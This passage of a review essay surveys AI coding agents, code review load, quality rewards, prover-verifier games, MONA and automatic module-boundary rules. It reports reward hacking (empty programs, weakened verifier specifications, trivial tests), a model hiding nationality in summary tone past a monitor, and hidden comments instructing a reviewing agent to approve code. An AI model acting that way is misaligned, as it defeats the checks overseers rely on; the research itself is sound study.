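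Projects whose complexity rose tended to add less code afterwards, which is some evidence that the projects slowed down because their code had become too tangled to extend. But the researchers calculated that complexity would have needed a threefold increase to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than they observed. They think many developers became frustrated with the tool and used it less. This can't be confirmed from the settings files, which show only that someone tried Cursor, not how long anyone kept using it. The projects adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, so most of them began with much weaker models than today's.

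### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Before a change joins the main code, its author normally submits it as a pull request, which a colleague reads and either approves or returns for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines what happens to this step when AI writes most of the changes. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI.

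The company reached the goal in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Almost all of this drop was in reviews with written comments, which fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many others without comment. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

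A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and it seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the load read each one as closely as before.

The company had no visible quality crisis. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These signals are coarse, and He and colleagues point out that they miss unnoticed defects, service failures and code that has become harder to change. An input check like the one in the price example could be missing for months before anyone needed it.

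AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Reviewers did not ask for more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to be due more to reviewers' limited attention than to faulty code.

### Five agents compared

Results also depend on which agent wrote the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. He counted how often projects undid merged changes within 90 days.

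| Author | Changes undone within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human one. Kraishan concludes that the differences between agents matter more than the difference between agents and people. That may be right, but people chose which agent to use for each job, and Codex may have received easier ones. The comparison with people is also less reliable because the human pull requests came from 810 projects, and about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects, where maintainers may have had different habits about undoing changes.

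Kraishan had review data only for agents, so we can't tell from his figures whether people review agents' code more or less carefully than each other's. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. They were also by far the largest, which may explain the delay, although Kraishan did not test this.

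### The case for handing review to agents

If reviewers can't keep up, one answer is to have agents replace people as the routine inspectors of code, as Monperrus (2026) recommends in *The End of Code Review*.

The argument for having agents review code starts from the limits of human review. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, yet studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and seldom catch deep errors in logic. An agent can read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function that a change touches, and it is as thorough at the end of the week as at the start. When it finds a fault, it can write a correction and run the tests.

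Monperrus then argues that the common compromise, in which agents write code and people must approve it, is the worst arrangement. The code looks plausible and passes its tests, and a busy reviewer cannot spare the effort to check it properly, so the reviewer approves it. The review delays the work but provides only the appearance of a check, and the problem gets worse as agents write faster.

The data from the company whose output doubled, published a month later, fit this account well. People there handled the extra load mainly by approving changes without comment, AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the rate of reverted changes did not rise. The proposal is also more moderate than its title. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for. Agents would approve the rest and pass on anything they were unsure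 about.

### What agent reviewers might miss

Monperrus's evidence that agents review code well is weaker than the evidence that they write it well. Much of it consists of scores on SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix a known problem, which is a different skill from noticing one that nobody has reported. He cites an article from 2015, before coding agents existed, for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code. The newer company data support that claim better, but they don't show that the AI reviewers caught what the people missed.

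Reviewers may also share the author's blind spots, particularly if the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Monperrus proposes using several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, and requiring them to agree. This helps less if the agents tend to notice the same things, and there is some evidence from reviews of scientific papers that they do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers.

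The same comparison is also evidence against relying on human reviewers alone. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, and an AI and a human reviewer overlapped only 5.1% of the time. These reviews were of papers rather than code, but the figures support using a mixed panel of AI and human reviewers over either kind alone.

Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. Someone who submits a change could hide instructions in a comment or a variable name that tell the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this, and that human reviewers have no equivalent weakness. This alone seems a good reason to keep a person involved in public projects that accept code from strangers.

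Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people responsible for it. Monperrus suggests that agents can write explanations whenever a change is merged, but a team that no longer reads the changes may not read the explanations either. When the agents then pass on a change they are unsure about, the person who receives it may know too little about the program to judge. This is the most serious weakness in the plan, which relies on people to judge the hardest cases but removes the routine review that keeps them able to do so. Monperrus recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for some of the loss.

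He also responds to the concern that agents can't judge whether a change suits the overall design. He thinks design documents and separate architecture reviews should deal with that, since reviewers of individual changes rarely do. That is true of many teams. But the bloated main function in SlopCodeBench grew gradually, and perhaps no single step looked like an architectural decision. A periodic review could catch such growth if it examined the code as well as the documents.

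The plan depends most on recognizing which changes are risky. The agent that added the "disabled" property had only been asked to fill in missing code, a very routine task, and the result passed every existing test. A person who approved the change without comment would also have missed the fault. A reviewer who knew that the dialog box was supposed to open might have caught it, and so might an agent with a written contract to check the code against.

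## Training and selecting models for code that others can check

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, and the reward usually comes from running the code against tests. A bloated function or a missing input check therefore does not lower the reward if the tests still pass. Researchers have tried adding rewards for the properties reviewers need.

Papers often group three properties of code under "quality" or "maintainability". Style covers what is visible in a line or a single function, such as names, type annotations and unused code. Legibility is how well a reader with limited time can tell whether the work is correct. Module boundaries concern how the program is divided into parts. Style is the easiest to score automatically, and researchers have mostly tried rewards that measure it.

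### A reward from program analysis

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAL, a method that combines unit tests with program analysis, which inspects code without running it. For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy, a tool that checks the types in Python code. In one example, a function declares its temperature input as text and then does arithmetic on it. MyPy flags the contradiction and the missing declaration of the function's return type.

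The reward for a program is:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × (share of unit tests passed)

Quality is 1 if the analysis finds no problems and 0 if it finds any. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. A program that cannot run gets −1. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion weights on 519 programming problems not used in its training.

| Method | Passed all unit tests | Passed the type checker | Passed both |
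|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Training on examples of clean code | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for the type checker only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reward for both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the type checker to the reward cost nothing in correctness here, and it worked far better than asking for maintainable code.

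A separate experiment on database queries shows that a property can deteriorate sharply when training doesn't reward it. A program is open to SQL injection if it pastes a user's text straight into a database command, because an attacker can then type in commands. The original 7-billion-weight model avoided this flaw in 88% of its programs. After training that rewarded only passing tests, it passed more tests but avoided the flaw in only 6% of its programs. When training also rewarded passing a security check, all its programs passed the check, and it did as well on the tests as when only tests were rewarded.

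The results are weaker evidence of maintainability. The tool that supplied the reward also graded the final code, so the table shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy. Type annotations help a reviewer because they state part of a function's interface, but they don't show whether the program has the right functions. The reference solutions for these problems averaged only 152 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), so there was little code to divide into modules.

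*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) tried a similar reward based on an industry list of quality measures. It reports better code than a control run without that reward, with no extra computation when the trained model is used. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) traced each warning from a style checker back to the tokens that caused it, so that training could penalize those tokens instead of the whole program. The small model's success rate on basic Python problems rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. But the paper reports only whether programs ran and gave correct results, so it's unclear whether their style improved.

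### Empty programs with good scores

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments, since an empty file has no type errors or security holes.

The effect of a quality-only reward depended on the model. In the later experiments, code from a model with half a billion weights passed the type checker 99.8% of the time after this training, but the model solved only 4.4% of the problems, down from 19.7%. The 7-billion-weight model lost almost no correctness, as the table shows. This may be because a strong model can easily write working programs that also satisfy the checker.

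Combining the two rewards helps, but a weighted sum can still give odd results. If α is one half, a program that runs but does nothing and passes no tests earns 0.5 for its clean code, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one type annotation. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends making rewards for secondary goals depend on correctness where possible. The program that does nothing would then get no reward.

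Models can still exploit stricter checkers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model against a formal verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If the model can edit the specification, it can weaken a postcondition until any program satisfies it, or tighten a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs. The verifier then certifies a program that no engineer would accept. To address this, the paper uses a separate audit that can overrule the verifier.

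### Reward models that score readability

Program analysis can find a missing annotation but not a misleading name. A reward model might find a misleading name because it learns to score work from examples of what people preferred. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models to score code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability together. A user can ask for a score on any subset of these.

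The training data included more than 350,000 pairs of code samples in which one was better by some criterion. To collect such pairs, the researchers used changes that GitHub projects had accepted, assuming that an accepted change shows what the project preferred. They also built a test set of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and found that existing reward models had limited ability to judge anything except correctness.

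A good result on this test means that the reward model's scores match past choices between two versions of some code. Paul and colleagues wanted their models to be robust enough to use in training, but their study examines how well the models score code. It does not show whether a coding model trained on the readability score would write code that people can review faster or change more safely.

Kadam's October 2026 review, whose erosion scores appeared earlier, discusses several studies that give reason to doubt language models as judges of code. In one, the models' readability scores had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another, every model changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. These studies did not test the *Themis* models, which may do better, but a coding model trained on a score with this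 weakness could learn to add comments instead of improving the code.

Each pair from GitHub also came from a change to a single file. These pairs can teach a model that a shorter function or a clearer name is better, but they provide little evidence about how to divide a program into files. A badly divided program might therefore still score high for "maintainability" because of its style and the readability of its individual parts.

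### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach measures legibility by testing whether a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover had to write either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role) that the verifier would score highly.

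Training went in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using solutions from the provers so far.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning in both roles, with higher rewards for more convincing solutions that fit the assigned role.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting weights and repeat.

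The sneaky role prevents the verifier from relying on appearances. If the verifier accepts anything long and confident, the sneaky prover will write long, confident errors, and these become training data for the next verifier. The errors became subtler over the rounds. In one example from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is tidy, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

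Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the model solved each problem in several ways at once and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging these solutions. When training used the game, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems.

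Legibility came with lower accuracy, however. The helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

The verifier's size also mattered. In the main experiment, it was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This adds to the doubts about having agents review code written by the same model.

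The evidence comes from short problems with known answers, not from code, although the paper uses a terse sorting program to illustrate the problem. The finding that the sneaky solutions increasingly fooled people comes from a flawed pilot study. Its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or learned from practice. The game also tests only whether someone can find an error in a solution, not whether the solution has parts that could be replaced.

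### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model found the answer and another turned the work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the same final answer. If the solver's answer was wrong, the translator lost reward for being more convincing than average.

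The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% after translation and 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. Translation therefore lost almost no accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people and observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured. Their ordinary game also did far worse than OpenAI's, and they acknowledge that this may be partly because the model had no space to work out an answer before writing its proof.

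Programmers often do something similar when they get a program working and then tidy it up. The translation step is harder to check for code than for school problems, where two solutions agree if they end in the same number. A translated program has to do the same thing as the original for every input that matters. A translator could introduce unnoticed changes in error handling, like those in the CodeThread study, and make a program easier to read but less dependable.

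### Approving each step

A model that works in several steps can set up an early step to make a later one easier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *MONA* (2025), using a task in which a model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but the researchers deliberately did not have it judge whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

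Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so the reward for the code also influences how the model learns to write tests. If thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 and the code passes 60% of them, the total is 1.5. If trivial tests also earn 0.9 and the code passes all of them, the total is 1.9, so training favours trivial tests. In the experiment, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if every test of a function that recognizes primes uses a prime, a function that always returns "true" will pass.

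The alternative is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Training improves each step using only that step's reward, but an overseer can include in that reward a judgement of how useful the step will be later. In the example, trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for the first step, so training no longer favours the trivial ones.

The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward affected the first step. Ordinary training achieved higher rewards, but MONA's code did better on high-quality tests that the model had not seen. The overseer did not have to notice that the tests were trivial. The setup was artificial, though. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

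### Information hidden in an ordinary summary

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of module boundaries. A model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The summary was meant to work as an interface that carried everything else relevant, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

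With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing each applicant's nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing wrong. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary presented her finances favourably when the application described her as Welsh, but stressed how little she had left over when it described her as English. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and confirmed that the decisions depended on it. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality.

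Viewed as modules, the two steps had become coupled through something their interface was not supposed to carry. Someone reading a single summary would have seen nothing unusual. Two parts of a program could become coupled in the same way if training rewards only their joint result.

A further test replaced the second step with a frozen copy of the model and based approval for a summary on how well that copy made the loan decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying out the plan. They left open how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines this question in a simple grid world, using approval learned from data.

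MONA can also rule out good solutions. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who approved one step at a time would probably have rejected that move, and might also have rejected the USC low-noise amplifier. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

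The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer's approval rewards steps whose value the overseer can see, so it measures legibility in a broad sense. It takes module boundaries into account only if the overseer looks for them.

### Choosing the best of several programs

Training is expensive, and a simpler method is to ask a model for several programs and keep the best one. Kadam found this method hard to beat. He reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, on ways to improve AI-written code, then tested many of the methods himself.

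Most methods in these studies improved the property they targeted, but only 70 of the studies measured any other kind of quality. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about correctness. In several cases, methods exploited a measure, including one where deleting code produced a perfect maintainability score.

In his own experiments, the standard for comparison was the best of four programs, chosen by a ranking based on automatic code checkers. Some other methods also make several calls to the model, so he gave each one the same number of calls. He then compared the results on measures that the ranking did not use: the complexity of the code, an AI judge's rating and two security benchmarks. With four models, this gave 16 comparisons per method. Choosing the best of four was at least as good, within the margin of error, in 13 to 16 of them for each of five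 approaches:

- asking for quality in the prompt
- planning before writing
- having the model criticize and revise its own work
- adding a reviewer agent
- retrieving helpful examples

Much of these methods' advantage over a single attempt therefore comes from making more calls. With only one call, asking for quality slightly increased the number of warnings for every model. This differs from SlopCodeBench, where a prompt listing bad habits greatly reduced erosion, but the two studies used different prompts, tasks and measures.

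Repeatedly sending the checker's warnings back to the model for correction reduced warnings more than choosing the best of four did, and so did training, including reinforcement learning with a combined reward. The improvement hardly appeared on other measures. The AI judge rated code from the correction loop lower on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Its ratings for the trained models stayed within 0.17 points of those for the best of four. Two human raters found no clear difference between the best of four and any of the other methods. These findings are a reason for caution about the REAL results, since rewarding a model based on a code checker can reduce warnings without producing code that readers prefer.

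Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. On their main target, 51 scored better than a single attempt, but only one beat choosing the best of several attempts by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Another 22 did significantly worse.

Selection can also exploit a measure. With both Gemma models, choosing among more programs kept reducing warnings, but on one benchmark the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests. The ranking sometimes put a clean but incorrect program first.

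The review should be read with some caution because its single author used language models to screen the papers and extract their data. He disclosed this and had an engineer recheck samples without seeing the models' decisions. The engineer agreed with the models on 91% of decisions about titles and abstracts, 80% of those about full papers, and 79% of judgements about whether a technique had helped or harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening, and was also the main judge of code quality and one of the models tested. These problems affect the counts of published results more than the new experiments, for which he also used a second AI judge, human raters and automatic tests. But the comparison of 66 techniques covers only one model, and he could not check 14 of his implementations against published results.

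### A reward for module boundaries

The maintainability measures in these experiments mostly apply to short pieces of code, so they could miss a modular mirage. *MaintainCoder*, a paper in Kadam's review, found that teams of agents wrote code that scored high on a standard maintainability index but became less correct after the requirements changed.

Making such a change during training would give a more direct signal. One agent could write a program, another could add a feature to it, and the first could receive a reward if the second succeeded without breaking anything. CodeThread already measures something similar, though not as a training reward. But the loan experiment suggests that the first agent could learn to leave hints that help the second agent but mean nothing to a person, and keeping the second agent fixed might not prevent this. Changing the second agent often, or using several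 different models, might make such hints less useful.

An overseer could instead approve the proposed interfaces before the agent writes the code behind them, as in MONA. The agent would then be rewarded for divisions that the overseer expects to help with later changes, so it would have less reason to invent boundaries that only other agents can use. But the overseer's prediction could be wrong, and approving an interface doesn't ensure that the finished code respects it. The loan summaries, for example, had an approved form but still carried information they were supposed to leave out.

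## Automatic rules that stop an agent from crossing module boundaries

A tool can partly automate checking whether finished code respects its approved interfaces. When one file uses functions from another, the programmer normally declares this with an import, a line that names the other file. The tool can read every import in a program, compare it with a written rule about which parts may use which, and reject any change that breaks the rule.

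### Checking a three-layer program

Suppose an online shop has its screens in layer 3, its code for orders in layer 2 and its storage code in layer 1. A file may import from its own layer or a lower one. The tool first lists the imports:

- screens/checkout imports screens/currency and orders/total
- orders/total imports orders/price
- orders/price imports storage/catalogue
- screens/currency and storage/catalogue import nothing

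The tool then builds a dependency graph, with a dot for each file and an arrow from each file to every file it imports. If an arrow leads to a higher layer, the tool rejects the change. All the arrows above pass. Suppose an agent then makes storage/catalogue import screens/currency so that the catalogue can return prices with a currency sign. The tool rejects this change because the new arrow runs from layer 1 to layer 3. If it allowed the import, nobody could test or reuse the storage code without part of the screens code.

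Layer numbers don't catch files in the same layer that depend on each other. Suppose the agent adds a discount for large orders by making orders/price import orders/total, which already imports orders/price. Both files are in layer 2, but neither can now be tested or replaced alone. To find such cycles, the tool crosses out every file that imports nothing, then every file whose imports it has already crossed out, and so on. If any files are left, the program has a cycle. In the original program, the tool crosses out all five files. With the discount, it crosses out only currency and catalogue, because checkout needs total, total needs price, and price needs total.

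### From project instructions to checks

Dependency-checking tools are much older than coding agents, but someone had to write the rules in each tool's own format. Many projects now keep a file of plain-language instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. An agent may overlook a rule in this file or copy nearby code that breaks it. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the instructions into executable checks.

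ContextCov uses the file's headings to work out where each instruction applies, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" covers only backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a self-contained rule, and a coding agent writes a short Python program to check it. Developers can edit these programs before using them. When an agent breaks a rule, it receives a message that names the rule and the offending file or command, and can try again.

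Sharma's main example is Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Its instructions describe layers that run from "base", which holds general utilities, up to "workbench", the main application. In an invented scenario, an agent writes a function that converts file paths to a standard form. The function belongs in base, but the agent puts it in workbench/common because the code that needs it is there.

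At first, every import still points downwards, so the graph would contain a forbidden arrow only once a lower layer, such as the text editor, imported the function. ContextCov can catch the mistake sooner by checking where each file in the graph is stored. One of its checks allows only four subfolders of workbench (browser, services, contrib and api), so it would reject the new file.

But the same check would reject the code that needed the function, because "common" is not one of the four folders the instructions describe, even though they don't say that others are forbidden. Sharma has the system read ambiguous instructions strictly, reasoning that developers can correct a false alarm, while missed violations build up unnoticed.

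### Rules that need a model's judgement

A program can determine whether a file imports code from a higher layer or is in the wrong folder. Visual Studio Code's instructions also forbid changing a component by altering its storage keys, the names under which it saves data. Enforcing this rule requires working out which component owns each key and what the new code is for. ContextCov uses a language model to check such rules, but the model can only issue warnings because it may be wrong.

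ContextCov produced 788 checks for 12 projects. Of these, 158 were architectural rules that a program could decide, and 93 were architectural rules that needed a model. The rest concerned commands and coding style.

Many rules that developers write are also hard to check. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and found 357 sentences about which parts may import which. A program could check only 176 of them, partly because some of the others named parts that did not match any folder. The checkable rules came from 115 projects. The search may have missed unusually worded rules, but most projects' instruction files seem to contain no import rule that a program could check.

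### Results on 300 bug reports

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. A language model compiled an instruction file for each project from its existing guides and settings. The coding model, GPT-5.2, then worked with the instructions alone, with the instructions and a second model as critic, or with the instructions and ContextCov. The critic and ContextCov could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

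| Result | Instructions only | Critic model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no rule violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with instructions alone, and failed nine that it had solved. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), so enforcement did not make the agent less successful here, though the agent took 29% longer.

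The compliance figures are less reliable because ContextCov's checks supplied both the feedback and the score. Human annotators examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% genuine, so about one in six was a false alarm.

The critic's result is also odd. ContextCov's checks and the critic's own count reportedly both gave exactly 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, yet the two measures disagree widely in the other two conditions. One set of figures may have been copied from the other, so the comparison with instructions alone is safer.

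The experiment is a weak test of module boundaries because SWE-bench Lite includes only bugs whose original fix changed a single file, so the agent seldom had reason to rearrange a program. Sharma reports that ContextCov eliminated architectural violations but does not say how many there were without it. In the projects they studied, Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations among 7,480 commits to code that a rule covered. The rate was 0.29% for commits with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

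### Describing the architecture in advance

An agent may need less correction if it knows the plan from the start. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) asked six models to build the same task-management program from five descriptions. The descriptions contained the same information in different formats, from ordinary prose to typed interfaces, which list each module's functions and data in a programming language. The program's five services were not allowed to call each other and had to communicate through an event bus, a component that passes on announcements such as "task assigned". Each model worked from each description three times, and a language model scored each of the 90 programs out of 10.

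The format hardly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged between 8.33 and 8.50. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5.58 with prose and 7.25 with OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. The clearest result, which doesn't depend on the judge, is that Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the 25 required types of web request when working from prose and all of them with typed interfaces. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst with typed interfaces. Each combination was run three times, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

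Sonnet's scores depended more on whether it was given a description of the architecture than on the description's format. Its average score was 8.42 with a prose description and 5.08 when Canedo specified only what the program should do. Much of that gap was inevitable, because the judge marked the programs down for lacking an event bus that nobody had requested. The import checker found no violations in either group. Without a description of the architecture, the agent had put the data in a shared store, which import rules do not forbid.

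### Connections that the graph leaves out

A dependency graph can miss ways that modules affect each other. Two modules that write to the same database table can break each other even if neither imports the other. The wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit had the same weakness, because some cells affected the output even though no wire connected them to it.

Canedo's program has to notify the person assigned to a task when someone comments on it, but a rule stops the comment service from calling the task service to find out who that person is. One way round the rule is for the main program to give one service a link to another at start-up. The first service's file then contains no forbidden import, although it still calls the other service directly.

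The judge found links of this kind that the import checker had missed. For 11 of the 90 programs, the checker found no violations but the judge gave a score of 5 or less for obeying the constraints. The judge also made mistakes, and gave one program full marks despite a forbidden import that the checker had caught.

The graph also does not show duplicated logic, which import rules may encourage, because an agent that is not allowed to import a helper function can copy it instead. The graph does not record what one module expects of another either, such as the error for unknown items in the earlier price example. To protect such expectations, a team needs a contract for the function, plus tests or a proof that the code meets it.

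The tool can't judge whether the layers were a good choice either. A program written as one file has no forbidden imports, and an agent can remove a cycle by merging the files involved. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) describes a program-repair system with similar rules. Files that belong to no declared component can make that system's report invalid, which closes one loophole. The paper acknowledges that the system can test whether code conforms to a reviewed plan, but can't establish that the plan is the right one.

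### Meeting a limit with a poor design

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan et al., 2026) studied the difference between obeying rules and designing well. It gave four agents 20 design problems for processors, memory and other hardware, with limits on resources such as storage and chip area. Between 47% and 90% of submissions stayed within the limits, depending on the agent and the help it received.

In one problem, the agent had to write a policy for choosing which entry to discard from a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor may need again. The cache had 2,048 sets of 16 entries, and the policy could store only 256 bytes of its own information, or one bit per set. A checker counted the bits and rejected code that kept extra information elsewhere in the computer's memory, which import rules do not prevent.

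Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worked out the one-bit budget correctly and passed the check. The processor completed 0.354 instructions per clock cycle with the model's policy and 0.375 with the standard policy, which discards the entry that has gone unused longest. The comparison is harsh because the standard policy needs an exact record of the order in which 16 entries were last used, which takes at least 45 bits per set.

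The overall results are better evidence. Without a simulator, the agents produced 80 designs, of which 56 ran and met every limit, but 31 of those 56 performed worse than the reference design. With repeated feedback from a simulator, all four agents matched or beat the reference designs on average. The limits excluded some bad designs but didn't help the agents choose among the rest. Software has no simulator that shows how easy a program will be to change. The closest substitute may be to have other agents attempt later changes, as CodeThread did.

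### The cost of strict structure

Structural rules can also make working code harder to produce. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service from scratch under increasingly strict requirements. When the code had to have four layers with one-way imports, the share of test conditions that the programs met fell by about 9 percentage points. When the agents also had to use a particular database and a particular library to access it, the share fell by about 30 points in total for the more capable agents. The database requirement caused most of the loss.

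When Dente and colleagues ignored rule violations in the scoring, scores still dropped by 28 points, so these losses did not come mainly from penalties for breaking the rules. The agents mostly followed the required structure but made more mistakes within it, often in database queries.

ContextCov's agents, by contrast, solved more tasks when rules were enforced. They received feedback when they broke a rule, and they were repairing mature projects that already had a structure, whereas Dente's agents had to create one themselves. None of these experiments tested an enforced boundary over a long series of changes, where its benefits would be most likely to outweigh its drawbacks.

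### Who should write the rules

Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 of 184 checkable rules, or 18%, were already broken on the day someone wrote them, usually by older code. One project's developers told agents not to import a library of screen components because they were removing it, but the code still contained 132 such imports. A tool that required the whole program to follow the rule would block every change to that project. Listing the existing violations as exceptions and rejecting only new ones would be more practical.

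Someone also has to check that a rule written as a sentence has been translated correctly into a program. Ghimire and Damian's import checker initially reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but 18 of these reports were wrong, mostly because the check did not match what the rule meant. They also examined by hand 40 rules that appeared intact and found that the checker had missed violations of five.

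An agent could draft the rules, but if it infers them from the existing code, the rules may allow connections that were made by accident. Sharma suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to a badly worded rule. This is reasonable if a person must approve the correction. Otherwise, the agent can get past a rule by rewriting it, much as StrongDM's agents could rewrite a test to match their code.

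The people who approve the rules need to understand the design, but they don't have much to read. The instruction files for Sharma's 12 projects totaled 1,498 lines. Reviewers who can no longer read every change would probably spend their time better checking those lines carefully than approving more pull requests without comment.

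## Contracts and proofs checked by machine

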